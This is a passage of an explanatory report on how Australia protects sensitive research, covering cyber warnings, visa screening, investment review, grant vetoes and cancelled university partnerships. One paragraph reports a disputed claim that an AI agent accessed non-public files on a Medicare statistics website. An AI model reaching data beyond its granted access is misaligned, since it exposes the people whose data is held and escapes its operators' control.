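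ASD also warned organisations of possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times, which it said was a rise of almost 80%. Martin (2026), in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, divides these into more than 2,200 individual warnings, plus group warnings that went to more than 2,100 organisations. More than 1,100 of the individual warnings used previously secret intelligence. One alert about flaws in a web hosting program went to 340 organisations and led to more than 60 incidents being confirmed.

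The 80% increase implies about 2,450 warnings the year before, but ASD's previous report and IDM's *Enterprise Cyber Incident Costs Surge 219% in 2025 says ACSC* both put the number at just over 1,700. ASD may have changed what it counts, perhaps by including more of the group warnings. It may also have become better at spotting threats or more willing to warn about them, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean there were more attacks. Together, the warnings helped victims find more than 360 incidents, about one for every twelve warnings. ASD does not say how many attacks they prevented.

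The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that, according to ASD, state-sponsored hackers and criminals were using AI to attack at "greater scale than ever before". ASD named hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea as having targeted Australia or its allies. It said that state hackers mainly want sensitive or non-public information and that their targets include private businesses. It also said that defenders once had months to fix a newly discovered flaw but now have days or even hours.

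As Martin pointed out, ASD offered no data directly linking the faster attacks to AI, and it accepted that AI had not created new kinds of threat. The link is still plausible, because AI models have become good at finding software flaws and attackers can use the same models as everyone else. For a small laboratory that installs updates once a month, the advice means installing them much sooner.

Defence minister Richard Marles also wrote in the report's foreword of new threats from the "unintended actions of AI agents". In September Albanese had said that an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a Medicare statistics website in June, though some security researchers dispute his description. If he was right, files can leave an Australian system without anyone deciding to take them. Companies that give AI agents access to their code and data should probably restrict and log that access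 as they would for a new employee.

### Advice for start-ups

A company with 15 staff and one good model is unlikely to own critical infrastructure, so the 2018 Act does not usually reach it. The government offers it guidance instead. ASIO and its counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand produced *Secure Innovation*, which is written for young technology companies and has five parts:

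- **Know the threats.** Work out who might want the technology, and make someone senior responsible for security.
- **Secure the environment.** List the few things whose loss would ruin the company, and control who can reach them.
- **Secure the products.** Build security in from the start, and protect the intellectual property.
- **Secure the partnerships.** Check investors, suppliers and customers before sharing anything with them, and share only what each needs.
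- **Secure the growth.** Keep the checks up when hiring quickly or expanding overseas.

None of this is compulsory. The second part is the most useful for a company with little money, because protecting one model and one data set properly costs much less than protecting everything. The fourth is harder to follow, because a founder with three months of cash left will struggle to turn down an investor who wants to see the code.

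ASD's technical guidance is also advisory. For years its main recommendation was the Essential Eight, a list of basic measures such as prompt software updates, backups and a second step at login. Many federal agencies have to follow the list, but private companies generally do not. On 15 October 2026 ASD issued the ASD Essentials, which build on the Essential Eight and are due to replace it. ASD has also co-signed 2024 American-led guidance on AI systems, which recommends keeping model weights in an isolated store and using hardware protections where possible.

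Start-ups covered by the Privacy Act must take reasonable steps to protect personal information, and must tell people about a breach likely to cause them serious harm. Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt, but health services are not. Businesses above that turnover must also report any ransom they pay to hackers. These laws protect patients and customers and help the government track extortion, but a company that loses only its source code may not have to tell anyone.

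Ordinary crime gives companies a reason to follow security advice even when they don't have to. IDM reported that the average cybercrime incident cost a medium-sized business A$97,200 in 2024–25, and the measures that stop criminals also stop many spies. Contracts can make such measures compulsory. Companies that want certain defence work must join the Defence Industry Security Program, which sets requirements for their staff, buildings and networks. Large customers can write similar conditions into ordinary purchase contracts, so a small AI company may first face compulsory security requirements through a customer's contract.

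## How are foreign researchers, students and investors screened?

Technical security does little to stop someone a university or company has invited in, so Australia tries to screen some people and investors before they get access. The federal government checks many visa applicants for two kinds of technology risk, restricts former defence staff who want to work for foreign militaries, and reviews some foreign investments.

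Mistakes in visa screening are damaging in AI because the field depends heavily on migrants. *In Transit* (Laurenceson, Collinson et al., 2025) found that, as of 2023, 56% of elite AI researchers with an Australian graduate degree had done their undergraduate degree in China, and only one in eight had done theirs in Australia.

### The two visa tests

The older test dates from 2000. An applicant fails if the foreign minister, or an official the minister has authorised, determines that the applicant's presence in Australia "may be directly or indirectly associated" with the proliferation (spread) of weapons of mass destruction. Immigration officials must then refuse the visa. Proliferation includes helping to develop missiles or other devices that could deliver such weapons, so the test can affect people in fields like drone navigation. The full text of the test is in the Federal Court of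 Australia's *Zhu v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2025).

The newer test comes from the Australian Government's *Migration Amendment (Protecting Australia’s Critical Technology) Regulations 2022* (2022). An applicant fails if the home affairs minister finds "an unreasonable risk of an unwanted transfer of critical technology" by the applicant. Under the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2022), passing on information counts as a transfer, and harm to Australia's security or defence is one outcome that makes a transfer unwanted. A conversation could therefore be an unwanted transfer even if no export law forbids it.

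| | Weapons test | Critical technology test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Public Interest Criterion 4003(b) | Public Interest Criterion 4003B |
| In use since | 2000 | 1 April 2024 |
| Who decides | Foreign minister or an authorised official | Home affairs minister or a delegate |
| Ground for refusal | A possible link to weapons of mass destruction | An unreasonable risk of unwanted transfer |
| Visas covered | Most | Research students and many skilled or temporary workers |

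The critical technology test had no effect for two years because the government had not yet specified the technologies. The ones it chose are consistent with the List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Critical technology*. The government still doesn't regulate with that list, because the visa rules have their own, but an applicant may not notice the difference. The fields on the visa list are also much broader than the entries on the export control list, and they cover nearly any doctorate in machine learning.

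The test covers students applying for research degrees, their accompanying family members, visiting researchers, sponsored workers and several kinds of permanent migrant. It does not cover visitor visas or students applying for coursework master's degrees. A delegation touring a laboratory on visitor visas would therefore face only the weapons test and the ordinary checks.

Research students also need written approval before they move into a new course or thesis topic related to critical technology. A visa applicant passes unless the minister has found an unreasonable risk, but a student can't make this change until the minister is satisfied that there isn't one. If the minister later decides that a visa holder poses such a risk, cancellation is mandatory for every visa except certain protection visas and their associated bridging visas.

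### Refusals and delays

Home Affairs does not appear to publish how many people it refuses under either test. Court and tribunal records show five refusals under the weapons test, but those records include only people who challenged a decision.

In August and September 2025, Laurenceson and colleagues surveyed 371 Chinese nationals who had applied for visas to study or do research in Australia. Only one reported a refusal, 21% had their visa and 78% were still waiting. Successful applicants waited a median of six months, and about one in six waited more than a year. Applicants in engineering and technology reported a median of 8.5 months, compared with 3.5 months or less in the humanities, social sciences and business.

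The survey's respondents were recruited through academic networks, and applicants facing long waits have more reason to respond, so the typical wait is probably shorter than the survey found. Security checks could explain the longer waits in engineering, but the results don't prove that they do. The single refusal isn't very reassuring, because an applicant whose scholarship runs out during the wait may give up, which has the same result as a refusal but isn't counted as one.

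Visa grants give a rough idea of the test's overall effect. Sun, Collinson and colleagues (2026) report that the number of Chinese nationals granted postgraduate research visas fell 9%, from 2,563 in 2023–24 to 2,337 in 2024–25, the first full year of the critical technology test. The total for all countries barely changed. Other things could explain a fall of that size, and the 2024–25 figure was still 51% higher than in 2018–19. The statistics are not broken down by research field, so visas for AI research could have fallen sharply without the figures showing it.

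The Group of Eight, which represents large research universities, said that visa delays had largely affected students from China, India, Iran, Pakistan, the United States and Vietnam, according to Times Higher Education's *Doctoral dreams dashed as Canberra puts visa applications on hold*. Times Higher Education's *‘Sadness and frustration’ as Australia puts student visas on ice* (2026) reported that doctoral students were still complaining of long, unexplained waits in November 2026.

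### The Zhu case

Xiaolong Zhu, a Chinese citizen, has a master's degree in aeronautical engineering from Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence. He came to Australia on a tourist visa in March 2018 and applied for a student visa on 9 August. On 3 September, with no decision on his visa, he began a doctorate at the Queensland University of Technology on how several drones can navigate together without GPS.

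*Risks for a Chinese scholar* (Walker 2024) reported that in 2019 the national science agency, CSIRO, offered Zhu scholarships worth A$75,192 over two years, funded by Data61, its AI and robotics unit. One part of the federal government was therefore funding Zhu's research while another was still deciding whether he could stay to do it.

On 3 June 2020 an official acting for the foreign minister determined that Zhu's presence might be associated with weapons proliferation. Home Affairs asked him to comment but did not tell him what the finding was based on. Helen Klaebe, the university's pro vice-chancellor responsible for graduate research, wrote in his defence that the project had no direct or indirect link to weapons of mass destruction. According to Martinich, in *China drone boffin loses visa appeal over weapons claim*, it would use three or four drones, each weighing less than two kilograms,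 to find injured people inside buildings after a fire or earthquake. Klaebe did accept that larger drones could have "a dual purpose".

James Paterson, an opposition senator, replied that armies need drones that can keep flying when an enemy jams GPS. He is right, and the weight of the test drones is a weak defence, because navigation software can be adapted for a bigger aircraft. But finding a person in a cluttered room is a very different task from guiding a missile. The public evidence doesn't show how useful the work would have been to a weapons programme. It doesn't even show that the research led to the finding, which could have been based on Zhu's degree, his contacts or something else.

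Home Affairs refused the visa that October, and every later decision went against him:

| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2022 | Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Upheld the refusal |
| 11 November 2022 | Ambassador for arms control and counter-proliferation | Made the same finding again after Zhu asked for its withdrawal |
| 3 May 2024 | Federal Circuit and Family Court | Ruled that the weapons test was valid |
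| 11 August 2025 | Full Federal Court | Dismissed the appeal and ordered Zhu to pay costs |

The tribunal normally reconsiders a visa decision from scratch. In this case it held that it could overturn the refusal only if officials had the wrong person or had withdrawn the finding. It could not consider whether the finding was correct.

Zhu argued in court that the weapons test conflicted with the Migration Act. Under the Act, the immigration minister applies a general character test, usually with written reasons and a right to independent review. Zhu's lawyers said the weapons test took a question of character away from that minister and removed those protections. They relied on a 2012 High Court ruling that struck down a similar rule, under which an adverse ASIO assessment blocked a refugee's protection visa.

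All three Federal Court judges disagreed. They held that the weapons test deals with a foreign policy risk, not character, and that the Act allows both tests to coexist. The 2012 ruling depended on special protections for refugees. The judges did not decide whether Zhu had any link to weapons or whether his research had a military use, because neither question was before them.

### What the case shows

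The standard of proof is very low. A 2013 case concerned an Iranian student known as B60, who had won a government scholarship to study hydrogen-based clean energy at the University of Queensland. Justice John Dowsett held that "may" in the weapons test "implies a bare possibility" of an association. He added that applicants might not know what in their past had caused concern.

There is a reasonable case for a low standard, because a visa refusal is not a criminal conviction and the harm from helping a weapons programme could be enormous. But when a bare possibility is enough and applicants can't see the evidence, they can hardly correct a mistake. Dowsett accepted a defence official's evidence that disclosing the assessments would reveal how Australian agencies gather and analyse intelligence. According to The Australian (2024), he also saw a risk that the intelligence community could become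 preoccupied with its own importance.

Paterson told Walker that everyone who loses a visa on these grounds knows "exactly why it happened". Zhu said he didn't know, and the law did not require anyone to tell him. Michael Cope, president of the Queensland Council for Civil Liberties, argued that the government could protect its secrets and still disclose enough for people to answer the case against them. A short summary of the concern, such as "your previous laboratory works on missile guidance", would often reveal little about intelligence sources and would give an innocent applicant something to respond to.

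The critical technology test fits a case like Zhu's better, because officials can act on the risk that he will take home useful knowledge without having to link him to weapons of mass destruction. "Unreasonable risk" also seems to be a higher standard than a bare possibility, but it is unclear how much higher, and no court appears to have ruled on the question yet.

The case also shows that a check can do little once the work has begun. Officials made their finding 21 months into the doctorate, and Zhu kept his right to study while he appealed. *CSIRO cuts China WMD academic* (Walker, 2024) reports that CSIRO stopped working with him only in August 2022, almost two years after the refusal. The university kept him on and waived his tuition fees. Martinich reported that its website still listed him as a doctoral candidate in August 2025, although Walker-Munro and Young wrote that year that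 he had been allowed to finish and return to China. Zhu therefore had years to learn whatever the government wanted to protect, while under a serious accusation that he could not answer and that may have been wrong.

The critical technology test may not fix this. Home Affairs describes the approval rule for new topics as a condition on student visas, and Zhu never had a student visa. The deemed export rule would now require a permit to show someone like him unpublished technology on the control list, but not other material. A simpler solution would be for universities to wait for a visa decision before giving a new student access to sensitive work, which would be easier if decisions took weeks rather than months.

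### Talent recruitment programs

Visa checks also can't stop researchers who are already in Australia from taking on duties for a foreign state. Many governments run talent recruitment programs for scientists, and most of what these programs offer is ordinary, such as a salary, a laboratory and help with moving. The problem is that some contracts can require a researcher to file patents in the foreign university's name, recruit colleagues, set up a copy of their existing laboratory or keep the arrangement secret.

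Under a contract through China's Thousand Talents Program, Wuhan University of Technology offered Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, up to US$50,000 a month, living expenses and more than US$1.5 million for a laboratory. In return, he was to publish and apply for patents in the university's name. In 2021, an American jury convicted him of lying to investigators about the program and of tax offences. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on technology.

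Membership alone is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has done anything wrong. A professor who tells the university about a summer post in Shanghai gives it the chance to read the contract, strike out a clause on patents and keep certain projects separate. If the professor hides the post, the foreign employer could use the secret as leverage. Disclosure does not remove the risk, because a university can misread or ignore the contract, but it at least lets someone other than the person being paid decide whether the arrangement is acceptable.

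The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 goes further by barring staff of federal research agencies from foreign talent programs. It also denies federal research money to people in "malign" programs, which combine terms like those above with a sponsor in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Australia has no such legal ban, as Sun and colleagues note, and deals with the risk case by case. This is easier on researchers with harmless appointments, but it depends on honest disclosure.

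### Former defence staff

Australia is much stricter with people who have worked in defence. In late 2022, reports emerged that former Australian military personnel may have received approaches to train China's forces. Parliament responded with the Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act, in force since May 2024. Thomson Geer's *Legislative Update* (2024) describes two main offences, each with a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison:

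- **Former defence staff** may not do any work for the military or a government body of a relevant foreign country without authorisation.
- **Other citizens and permanent residents** may not give such bodies training in military tactics, techniques or procedures, or in items on the military part of the export control list, without authorisation.

A data scientist who has left the Department of Defence may therefore need authorisation to build a payroll system for a foreign government ministry. A university researcher who has never worked there could build the same system without authorisation, and could probably also teach general machine learning to a foreign army's engineers. But the researcher would need authorisation to teach them how to use AI to choose targets.

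The defence minister can exempt countries and groups of former staff, and there are exceptions for humanitarian work and official United Nations duties. The minister must refuse permission if the work would prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations. Applicants generally receive written reasons, with sensitive details removed, and can ask an independent tribunal to review the decision. Zhu went to court to get these protections, which Parliament gave to former defence staff even though they may know military secrets.

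### Foreign investment

A foreign state can also gain access to technology by buying into the company that owns it. The treasurer decides whether to allow such investments, with advice from the Foreign Investment Review Board. Since January 2021, foreign investors have needed approval before taking a "direct interest" in a national security business, whatever the price. A direct interest is usually a stake of at least 10%. A stake of at least 5% counts if the investor also has a commercial arrangement with the company, and a stake of any size counts if it gives the investor influence over the company's management or policy.

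National security businesses include owners of critical infrastructure, telecommunications companies and companies that make critical technology for military or intelligence use. Whether a technology company qualifies depends on its customers as well as its technology. A company that sells vehicle-recognition software to the army is a national security business, but one that sells nearly identical software to farmers may not be. If it isn't, a private foreign buyer could take it over without notifying the government, unless the price exceeded a threshold in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Foreign government investors, which include many state-owned companies, generally have to notify the government when acquiring a direct interest, whatever the price.

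If a deal needs approval only on security grounds, the treasurer considers whether it would be contrary to national security. Large deals face a broader national interest test, which also covers matters such as competition and tax. The treasurer can approve a deal, attach conditions or block it. He can also call in many unnotified deals up to ten years later and order the investor to sell. A last-resort power lets him reopen approvals given since 2021 if the investor misled the government or circumstances have changed enough to create a new security risk.

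Austal, a Western Australian company that builds warships for Australia and the United States, shows how conditions work. In March 2025 the South Korean group Hanwha bought 9.9% of its shares, just under the usual 10% trigger, and then sought to raise its holding to 19.9%. Treasurer Jim Chalmers approved the increase that December, on conditions that limited Hanwha's access to sensitive information, controlled how it could store that information and set criteria for its nominees to Austal's board. Conditions like these let a company accept foreign investment without handing over its designs, but someone has to keep checking who attends meetings and opens files.

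Forced sales are rarer. In 2024 Chalmers ordered five foreign investors to sell shares in Northern Minerals, a rare earths company, after blocking one of them from increasing its stake. The shares made up only about 10% of the company. A forced sale works well for a mine because the ore stays in the ground, but it works less well for an AI company because the investors may already have seen its code.

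The system is weakest where a foreign company gets the technology without buying much of the business:

- **Small stakes.** An investor with 4% of a start-up and no say in its management may still receive technical reports and demonstrations. A founder who needs more money has a strong reason to answer that investor's questions.
- **Licensing.** A foreign company can pay to use a model or its code without buying any shares. An ordinary licence of this kind generally doesn't need investment approval, and export controls apply only if the technology is on the list.
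- **Hiring a team.** In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI company, and paid about US$650 million, mainly to license its models. It did not buy the company. British competition officials decided that they could review the arrangement as a merger, and then cleared it. Australia's treasurer might try a similar argument about a licence and a mass hiring together, but hiring alone would probably fall outside the investment rules.

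Hiring is the hardest of these to control. If a foreign company offers all six engineers at a Melbourne start-up better jobs abroad, the engineers can usually accept. They are not allowed to take the start-up's files or reveal its trade secrets, but they can use their general skills and experience.

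## When can the government block a grant or a university partnership?

A minister can stop a university project even if it has passed every check on visas, exports and investment. The education minister can refuse it funding from the Australian Research Council (ARC), and the foreign minister can cancel the university's agreement with a foreign partner. Neither has to show that anyone broke the law. Both used these powers against universities in 2026, each giving at most a sentence of explanation.

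### The minister's veto over grants

Until 2024 the education minister had the final say on ARC grants. Three Liberal Party ministers vetoed a total of 27 humanities and social science projects that they considered a waste of money, according to Times Higher Education's *Labor minister vetos research grants on national security grounds* (2026). Before the current law on security vetoes, another Liberal minister, Dan Tehan, had already rejected five grants for national security reasons that he did not disclose.

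In March 2024 Parliament gave most approvals to a new ARC board. Jason Clare, the education minister, said this would "end the days of ministers using the ARC as a political plaything". The minister still approves grants in some large programmes, such as the ARC Centres of Excellence. The Australian Research Council's *ARC Research Security Framework* (2026) lists three powers he can use for reasons of security, defence or international relations:

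- Under section 47(8) of the ARC Act, he can order the board not to approve a grant.
- Under section 48(6), he can refuse a grant in one of the large programmes he still approves himself.
- Under section 52(1), he can end a grant that he or the board has already approved.

The Higher Education Standards Committee points out that the minister can't delegate the decision to refuse a grant to an official. Whenever the minister uses one of these powers, he has to inform the ARC board, Parliament and the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS).

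Under section 55 of the Act, the minister must consider any money the organisation has received from foreign governments for its research. He must also consider whether the organisation, or anyone on the project, has past or current links to foreign universities, governments, police forces, militaries or intelligence agencies, or to anyone under sanctions. He can also consider anything else he thinks appropriate.

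The compulsory part of that list does not directly cover what the project could be used for. An all-Australian team building software to find targets for drones might raise no concerns under it, while a study of soil bacteria would raise at least one if it involved a professor who once worked in Tehran. The minister can correct for this under the last item, but the Act leaves that to his judgement.

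On 14 May 2026 Clare told Parliament that he had used section 47(8) to refuse 13 grants, the first vetoes since the law changed. The Australian Research Council's *Update on Research Security* (2026) breaks them down by scheme:

| Scheme | What it mainly funds | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery Projects 2026 | Fundamental research | 6 |
| Linkage Projects 2025 | Research with outside partners | 5 (two in the first round, three in the second) |
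| Linkage Infrastructure, Equipment and Facilities 2026 | Shared research equipment | 2 |

The ARC board had intended to fund the six Discovery projects, so the vetoes did not simply remove weak applications. The ARC will not name the projects, universities or researchers, "for national interest reasons". At a Senate hearing on 5 June, its officials also refused to give the total value of the 13 grants. Senator David Pocock called this "almost comedic levels of government secrecy", according to Times Higher Education's *Australia to sharpen research security rules* (2026). The ARC said the money would go to future grant rounds.

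The government has decent reasons not to name a researcher it suspects of something it can't prove in public, but a single total for 13 grants in three schemes seems unlikely to identify anyone. The ARC has not given a breakdown by field or country either, so nobody outside government can tell whether any of the projects involved AI.

A veto only withholds Australian Research Council money. The university can still do the research with its own funds or another sponsor's, unless another law prevents it. The veto is therefore a good way to stop taxpayers from funding a risky project, but it does little to stop the knowledge from leaving Australia.

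### How the ARC screens an application

The ARC released its Research Security Framework the month Clare announced the refusals, too late to help those 13 applicants. They had some warning, because the ARC had introduced earlier screening and firmer disclosure rules for schemes that opened after 1 July 2024.

Suppose the Adelaide group that writes drone navigation software applies for a Discovery grant. One of its investigators holds an unpaid honorary post at a Chinese university with several defence laboratories.

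The investigator must declare the post before the application is submitted. The ARC asks about all foreign affiliations, including honorary and temporary ones, as well as foreign financial or in-kind support and talent recruitment programs. Researchers must keep this information up to date in the ARC's online system, and peer reviewers must make similar disclosures. The ARC says that declaring an affiliation does not necessarily make an application less likely to succeed.

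ARC staff then screen the application for links to critical technology, possible military uses, geopolitical sensitivities and foreign connections. The drone project would probably attract attention on all four. Many AI projects would attract some scrutiny because AI is a critical technology, but the government is also especially keen to fund AI research. In a March 2026 letter to the ARC board's chair, Clare named AI among the technologies he wanted the ARC to consider as national science priorities.

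Sun (2026) quotes Chris Cook, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering, who thinks this approach to AI and drones is becoming ridiculous. He compares it to banning pens and paper because people can write bad things with them. The Framework uses the technology only to decide which projects need a closer look. Cook's criticism would be fair if it blocked every dual-use project. Outsiders cannot judge whether Clare's vetoes were equally selective.

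For projects that need a closer look, the ARC consults public sources, the university and other government agencies. It considers how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Among other things, it looks at the applicants' co-authors, the people they recruit or supervise, and how close the technology is to practical use. It also looks at the project's potential to contribute to "bilateral sensitivities", which could describe research that merely annoys a foreign government, such as a study of how its censors use AI. The Framework also lists academic freedom as something to support, but doesn't explain what happens when that conflicts with avoiding bilateral sensitivities.

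If the ARC finds a concern, it generally asks the university to respond. The university has to propose measures for the particular risk, such as asking the Adelaide investigator to give up the honorary post or keeping unpublished code away from the Chinese partner. A copy of its general security policy isn't enough. If the ARC still isn't satisfied, it refers the application to the minister. Where serious uncertainty remains, the applicants lose in practice, because the Framework says that "the benefit of the doubt will be afforded to the national interest".

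The ARC will not contact the researcher about any of this. The university may, but the Framework does not require it to. A researcher could therefore lose a grant because the ARC confused two people with the same name, without getting the chance to correct the mistake. Mistakes about people's links happen, as the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI's) apology to one academic showed.

Checks continue after a grant starts. The university has to report new risks, including changes in people's affiliations, and the ARC can reassess the project if someone joins it or another agency supplies new information. Clare asked in his letter for advice on using his powers over existing grants. If the Adelaide investigator accepted a paid post in China halfway through the project, the ARC would first ask the university how it planned to manage the risk. If the plan was inadequate, the ARC would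 ask the minister to end the funding.

If a researcher hides the post, the ARC can recommend against the application as incomplete or misleading, funding may end for a project already under way, and the researcher may face a research integrity process. These penalties give people a good reason to disclose an awkward but harmless affiliation, but they matter less to someone who is deliberately taking technology and expects to leave the country before anyone finds out.

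### The Foreign Arrangements Scheme

The foreign minister's power comes from Australia's Foreign Relations (State and Territory Arrangements) Act 2020. The Act's original purpose was to stop state governments, local councils and public universities from undermining national foreign policy, and protecting technology was at most a secondary aim.

The Act has two tiers. A state or territory government needs the foreign minister's approval before it negotiates or signs an agreement with a foreign national government, although approval is automatic if the minister does not decide within 30 days. Universities are in the lower tier, so they have to notify the minister of their agreements but don't need prior approval. Until August 2026, the minister could cancel or change an agreement that was likely to harm Australia's foreign relations or conflict with its foreign policy.

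Universities only have to notify the government of agreements with foreign governments and with foreign universities that lack "institutional autonomy". Under the original rules, a foreign university could lack autonomy if the law or its governing documents required its academics to serve a political doctrine in their teaching and publications, according to the University of Newcastle's *Foreign Arrangements Scheme*. Universities would often have to report an agreement with a Chinese public university, but not normally one with Oxford.

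The scheme also had two large exclusions. The *FAQs* for public universities on the Australian National University's website explain that it did not cover agreements with commercial corporations or academics acting in their own right. It probably would not have covered an agreement with the foreign company that offered a university an AI supercomputer.

Rosemary Huxtable, a former senior public servant, reviewed the scheme and reported in February 2025. She found that it gave the federal government a clear view of universities' foreign agreements, but wanted it to concentrate on the risky ones. Universities told her they had too much to check. Future Campus' *More trust for unis to manage their own foreign affairs* reports that they had registered 11,800 agreements. Monash University had looked at 26,000 arrangements to find the 3,000 it submitted, and the University of New South Wales had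 examined 1,600 and gave notice of 800.

Ministers have rarely used their power to cancel or change agreements. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Foreign Arrangements Scheme Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 599 ministerial decisions by the end of 2025. Of these, 595 were approvals for state and territory governments, and four cancelled or changed an existing agreement. The public register held 12,941 agreements at the time.

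### From COMAC to Shandong

The government did not use the 2020 Act against Monash University's partnership with COMAC, the Chinese state-owned company that makes the C919 airliner, despite security concerns. In 2019 the American security company CrowdStrike had alleged that Chinese state hackers stole technology from several of the aircraft's foreign suppliers.

The government may have been unable to block the COMAC agreement. If COMAC counts as a commercial corporation despite its state ownership, the foreign minister had no power over the agreement. The government's inaction would then be weak evidence of how dangerous it thought the partnership was. But the minister's lack of power would be a serious weakness in the scheme, because an aircraft manufacturer is a more obvious destination for military technology than most universities.

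In the other case, the government reviewed Macquarie University's partnership with Nanjing Normal University but did not cancel it. The commercial exclusion can't explain this, because Nanjing Normal is a public institution that could fall under the scheme. No public explanation appears to exist. The government may have found nothing wrong, or the two universities may have changed the arrangement.

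In 2026 the foreign minister, Penny Wong, became much more willing to intervene:

| Date | Australian side | Foreign side | Subject | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Victorian government | Governments of China, Iran and Syria | Two Belt and Road agreements with China, and older agreements on education and science | Minister cancelled all four |
| April 2026 | University of Sydney | A medical university in Russia and a tuberculosis centre in Belarus | Patient data for research on drug-resistant tuberculosis | Minister barred both before they began |
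| August 2026 | Australian National University (ANU) | Shandong University | Undergraduate science degrees | Minister cancelled it, with effect by January 2027 |
| August 2026 | University of Queensland | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Pain relief from a native plant's proteins | Minister cancelled it |

The ANU decision in August 2026 was the first time a minister cancelled university agreements already in operation. Times Higher Education's *Canberra cancels foreign teaching and research deals* (2026) wrongly called it the first termination under the 2020 Act. The then foreign minister, Marise Payne, had cancelled Victoria's four agreements five years earlier. The ANU decision was also not the first against a university, since the Sydney decisions came in April.

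#### The tuberculosis data

The Sydney decisions show that the scheme is still a foreign policy tool. The university said it would have received anonymous patient data and sent none to Russia or Belarus. If that is right, the projects posed little risk of leaking Australian technology. The government more likely acted because of Australia's opposition to the war in Ukraine. DFAT's *Foreign Arrangements Scheme Annual Report 2024* (2025) says the government had already brought all new agreements with Russian and Belarusian universities into the scheme in December 2024, whether or not those universities had institutional autonomy.

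#### The Shandong college

ANU's partner was a joint science college in Weihai, Shandong province. When the Chinese government approved it in 2019, it had room for 1,200 students and offered mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, according to China Daily's *Shandong University joins hands with Australian National University to establish college* (2019). Students spent three years there before transferring to Canberra.

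Brian Schmidt, an astrophysicist who approved the agreement as ANU's vice-chancellor, said that it had "no research capability at all" and carried almost no risk. He said he had "no idea" why the government had singled it out. Wong said only that she had acted to "protect sensitive research, sovereign capability and national security". *Australia's scrapping of university deals with China prompts security debate* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that both August decisions followed advice from intelligence agencies.

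The government seems to have been more concerned about the partner than the courses. Julian Hill, the assistant minister for international education, noted that the United States had recently blacklisted Shandong University. ASPI has also warned that the university has links to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. A teaching partnership can lead to research projects, and its best students may go on to doctorates in sensitive fields. But officials can check research students individually when they apply for visas, so ending the whole college was a drastic way to manage that risk.

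The decision also gives other universities little guidance. The Department of Education (2026) counted 22 joint institutes and 101 joint programs between Australian and Chinese universities after a round of approvals in May. Some of the Chinese partners may also have defence links. The government has not said how close those links must be for it to block a partnership, or whether an American listing is enough by itself.

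#### The stinging tree

The Queensland project studied proteins from the giant Australian stinging tree, whose sting is extremely painful. Researchers hoped that learning how these proteins act on nerves would lead to better pain relief, but the same knowledge might conceivably help someone cause pain. Brendan Walker-Munro, a research security expert at Southern Cross University, told Pearlman that the government may have feared the research could lead to a weapon for crowd control or chemical warfare.

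The university said that the proteins were not on the Defence and Strategic Goods List and that it had registered the agreement more than 30 months earlier, but neither point protected it. The foreign minister can object to an agreement on any subject, not only technology on that list. Registration only informs the government of an agreement, and a university that hears nothing back has not received approval.

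Because of the cancellation, the ARC also suspended the grant that was to support the study and began discussing with the university whether the work could continue without the Chinese partner. If it can, this would be better than a grant veto, because Australia would keep the research and lose only the collaboration. However, the Chinese scientists might have contributed expertise that is hard to replace.

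Xinhua's *China blames Australia's curbs on university partnerships* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry accused Australia of "overstretching the concept of national security". Judging by public descriptions, none of the four university projects that Wong stopped in 2026 was mainly about AI. But an AI project would be at least as easy to describe as dual-use, and the stinging tree case suggests that a fairly remote military application may be enough to stop a project.

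### What Parliament changed on 20 August

Ten days after Wong ended the Shandong agreement, Parliament widened the scheme. The government had introduced the bill in July to carry out Huxtable's recommendations, and parts of it reduced paperwork. Universities can notify an agreement in one step instead of several, for example, and the public register will no longer list expired agreements. Other parts gave the government considerably more power:

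| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking an agreement | Harm to foreign relations, or conflict with foreign policy | "National interest" replaces foreign relations |
| Overseas campuses of Australian universities | Outside the scheme | Inside it |
| Projects that researchers arrange themselves | Outside the scheme | Universities must assess the risk |
| Test of a foreign university's autonomy | National laws and the university's own documents | Conditions across the country, including censorship |
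| Agreements with Russian and Belarusian universities | Universities notify new ones | Universities notify existing ones too |
| Adverse advice from ASIO | ASIO has to tell the university, which can seek a review | ASIO can keep it secret, and the amendments exclude review |

The change to the autonomy test should save universities work, because they no longer have to find and translate the statutes of every foreign partner. It also closes a loophole for foreign universities that are independent by law but whose academics can publish only what state censors allow. Times Higher Education's *Branch campus partnerships risk veto under new Australian bill* (2026) reports that such universities no longer count as autonomous.

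The same article says dual and joint degrees remain outside the scheme. Universities probably should not rely on that too heavily, because a few weeks later Wong ended a partnership devoted to teaching.

#### Projects between individual researchers

Before the amendments, the scheme did not cover professors who worked together, even for years, if neither university had signed anything. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) criticised the bill for omitting these collaborations, and Ted O'Brien, the opposition's foreign affairs spokesman, called the omission "a gaping hole". Closing this gap was the one significant change that Parliament made to the bill.

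According to the Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Stronger safeguards for Foreign Arrangements* (2026), universities must now assess whether research projects could harm the national interest or conflict with foreign policy, and must have processes for finding and managing risky ones. The duty makes sense for AI, where two people can develop a method together using only a shared folder. But it will be hard to carry out, because universities can't assess collaborations they don't know about.

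Reports differ on how far the change goes. Times Higher Education's *Enhanced research veto powers rushed through Australian parliament* (2026) says that the minister can veto these projects and that universities must disclose the risky ones. Wong's statement mentions only the universities' duties to assess and manage them. The difference matters to researchers because a university might only impose conditions on a project that a minister would stop.

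#### Secret advice from ASIO

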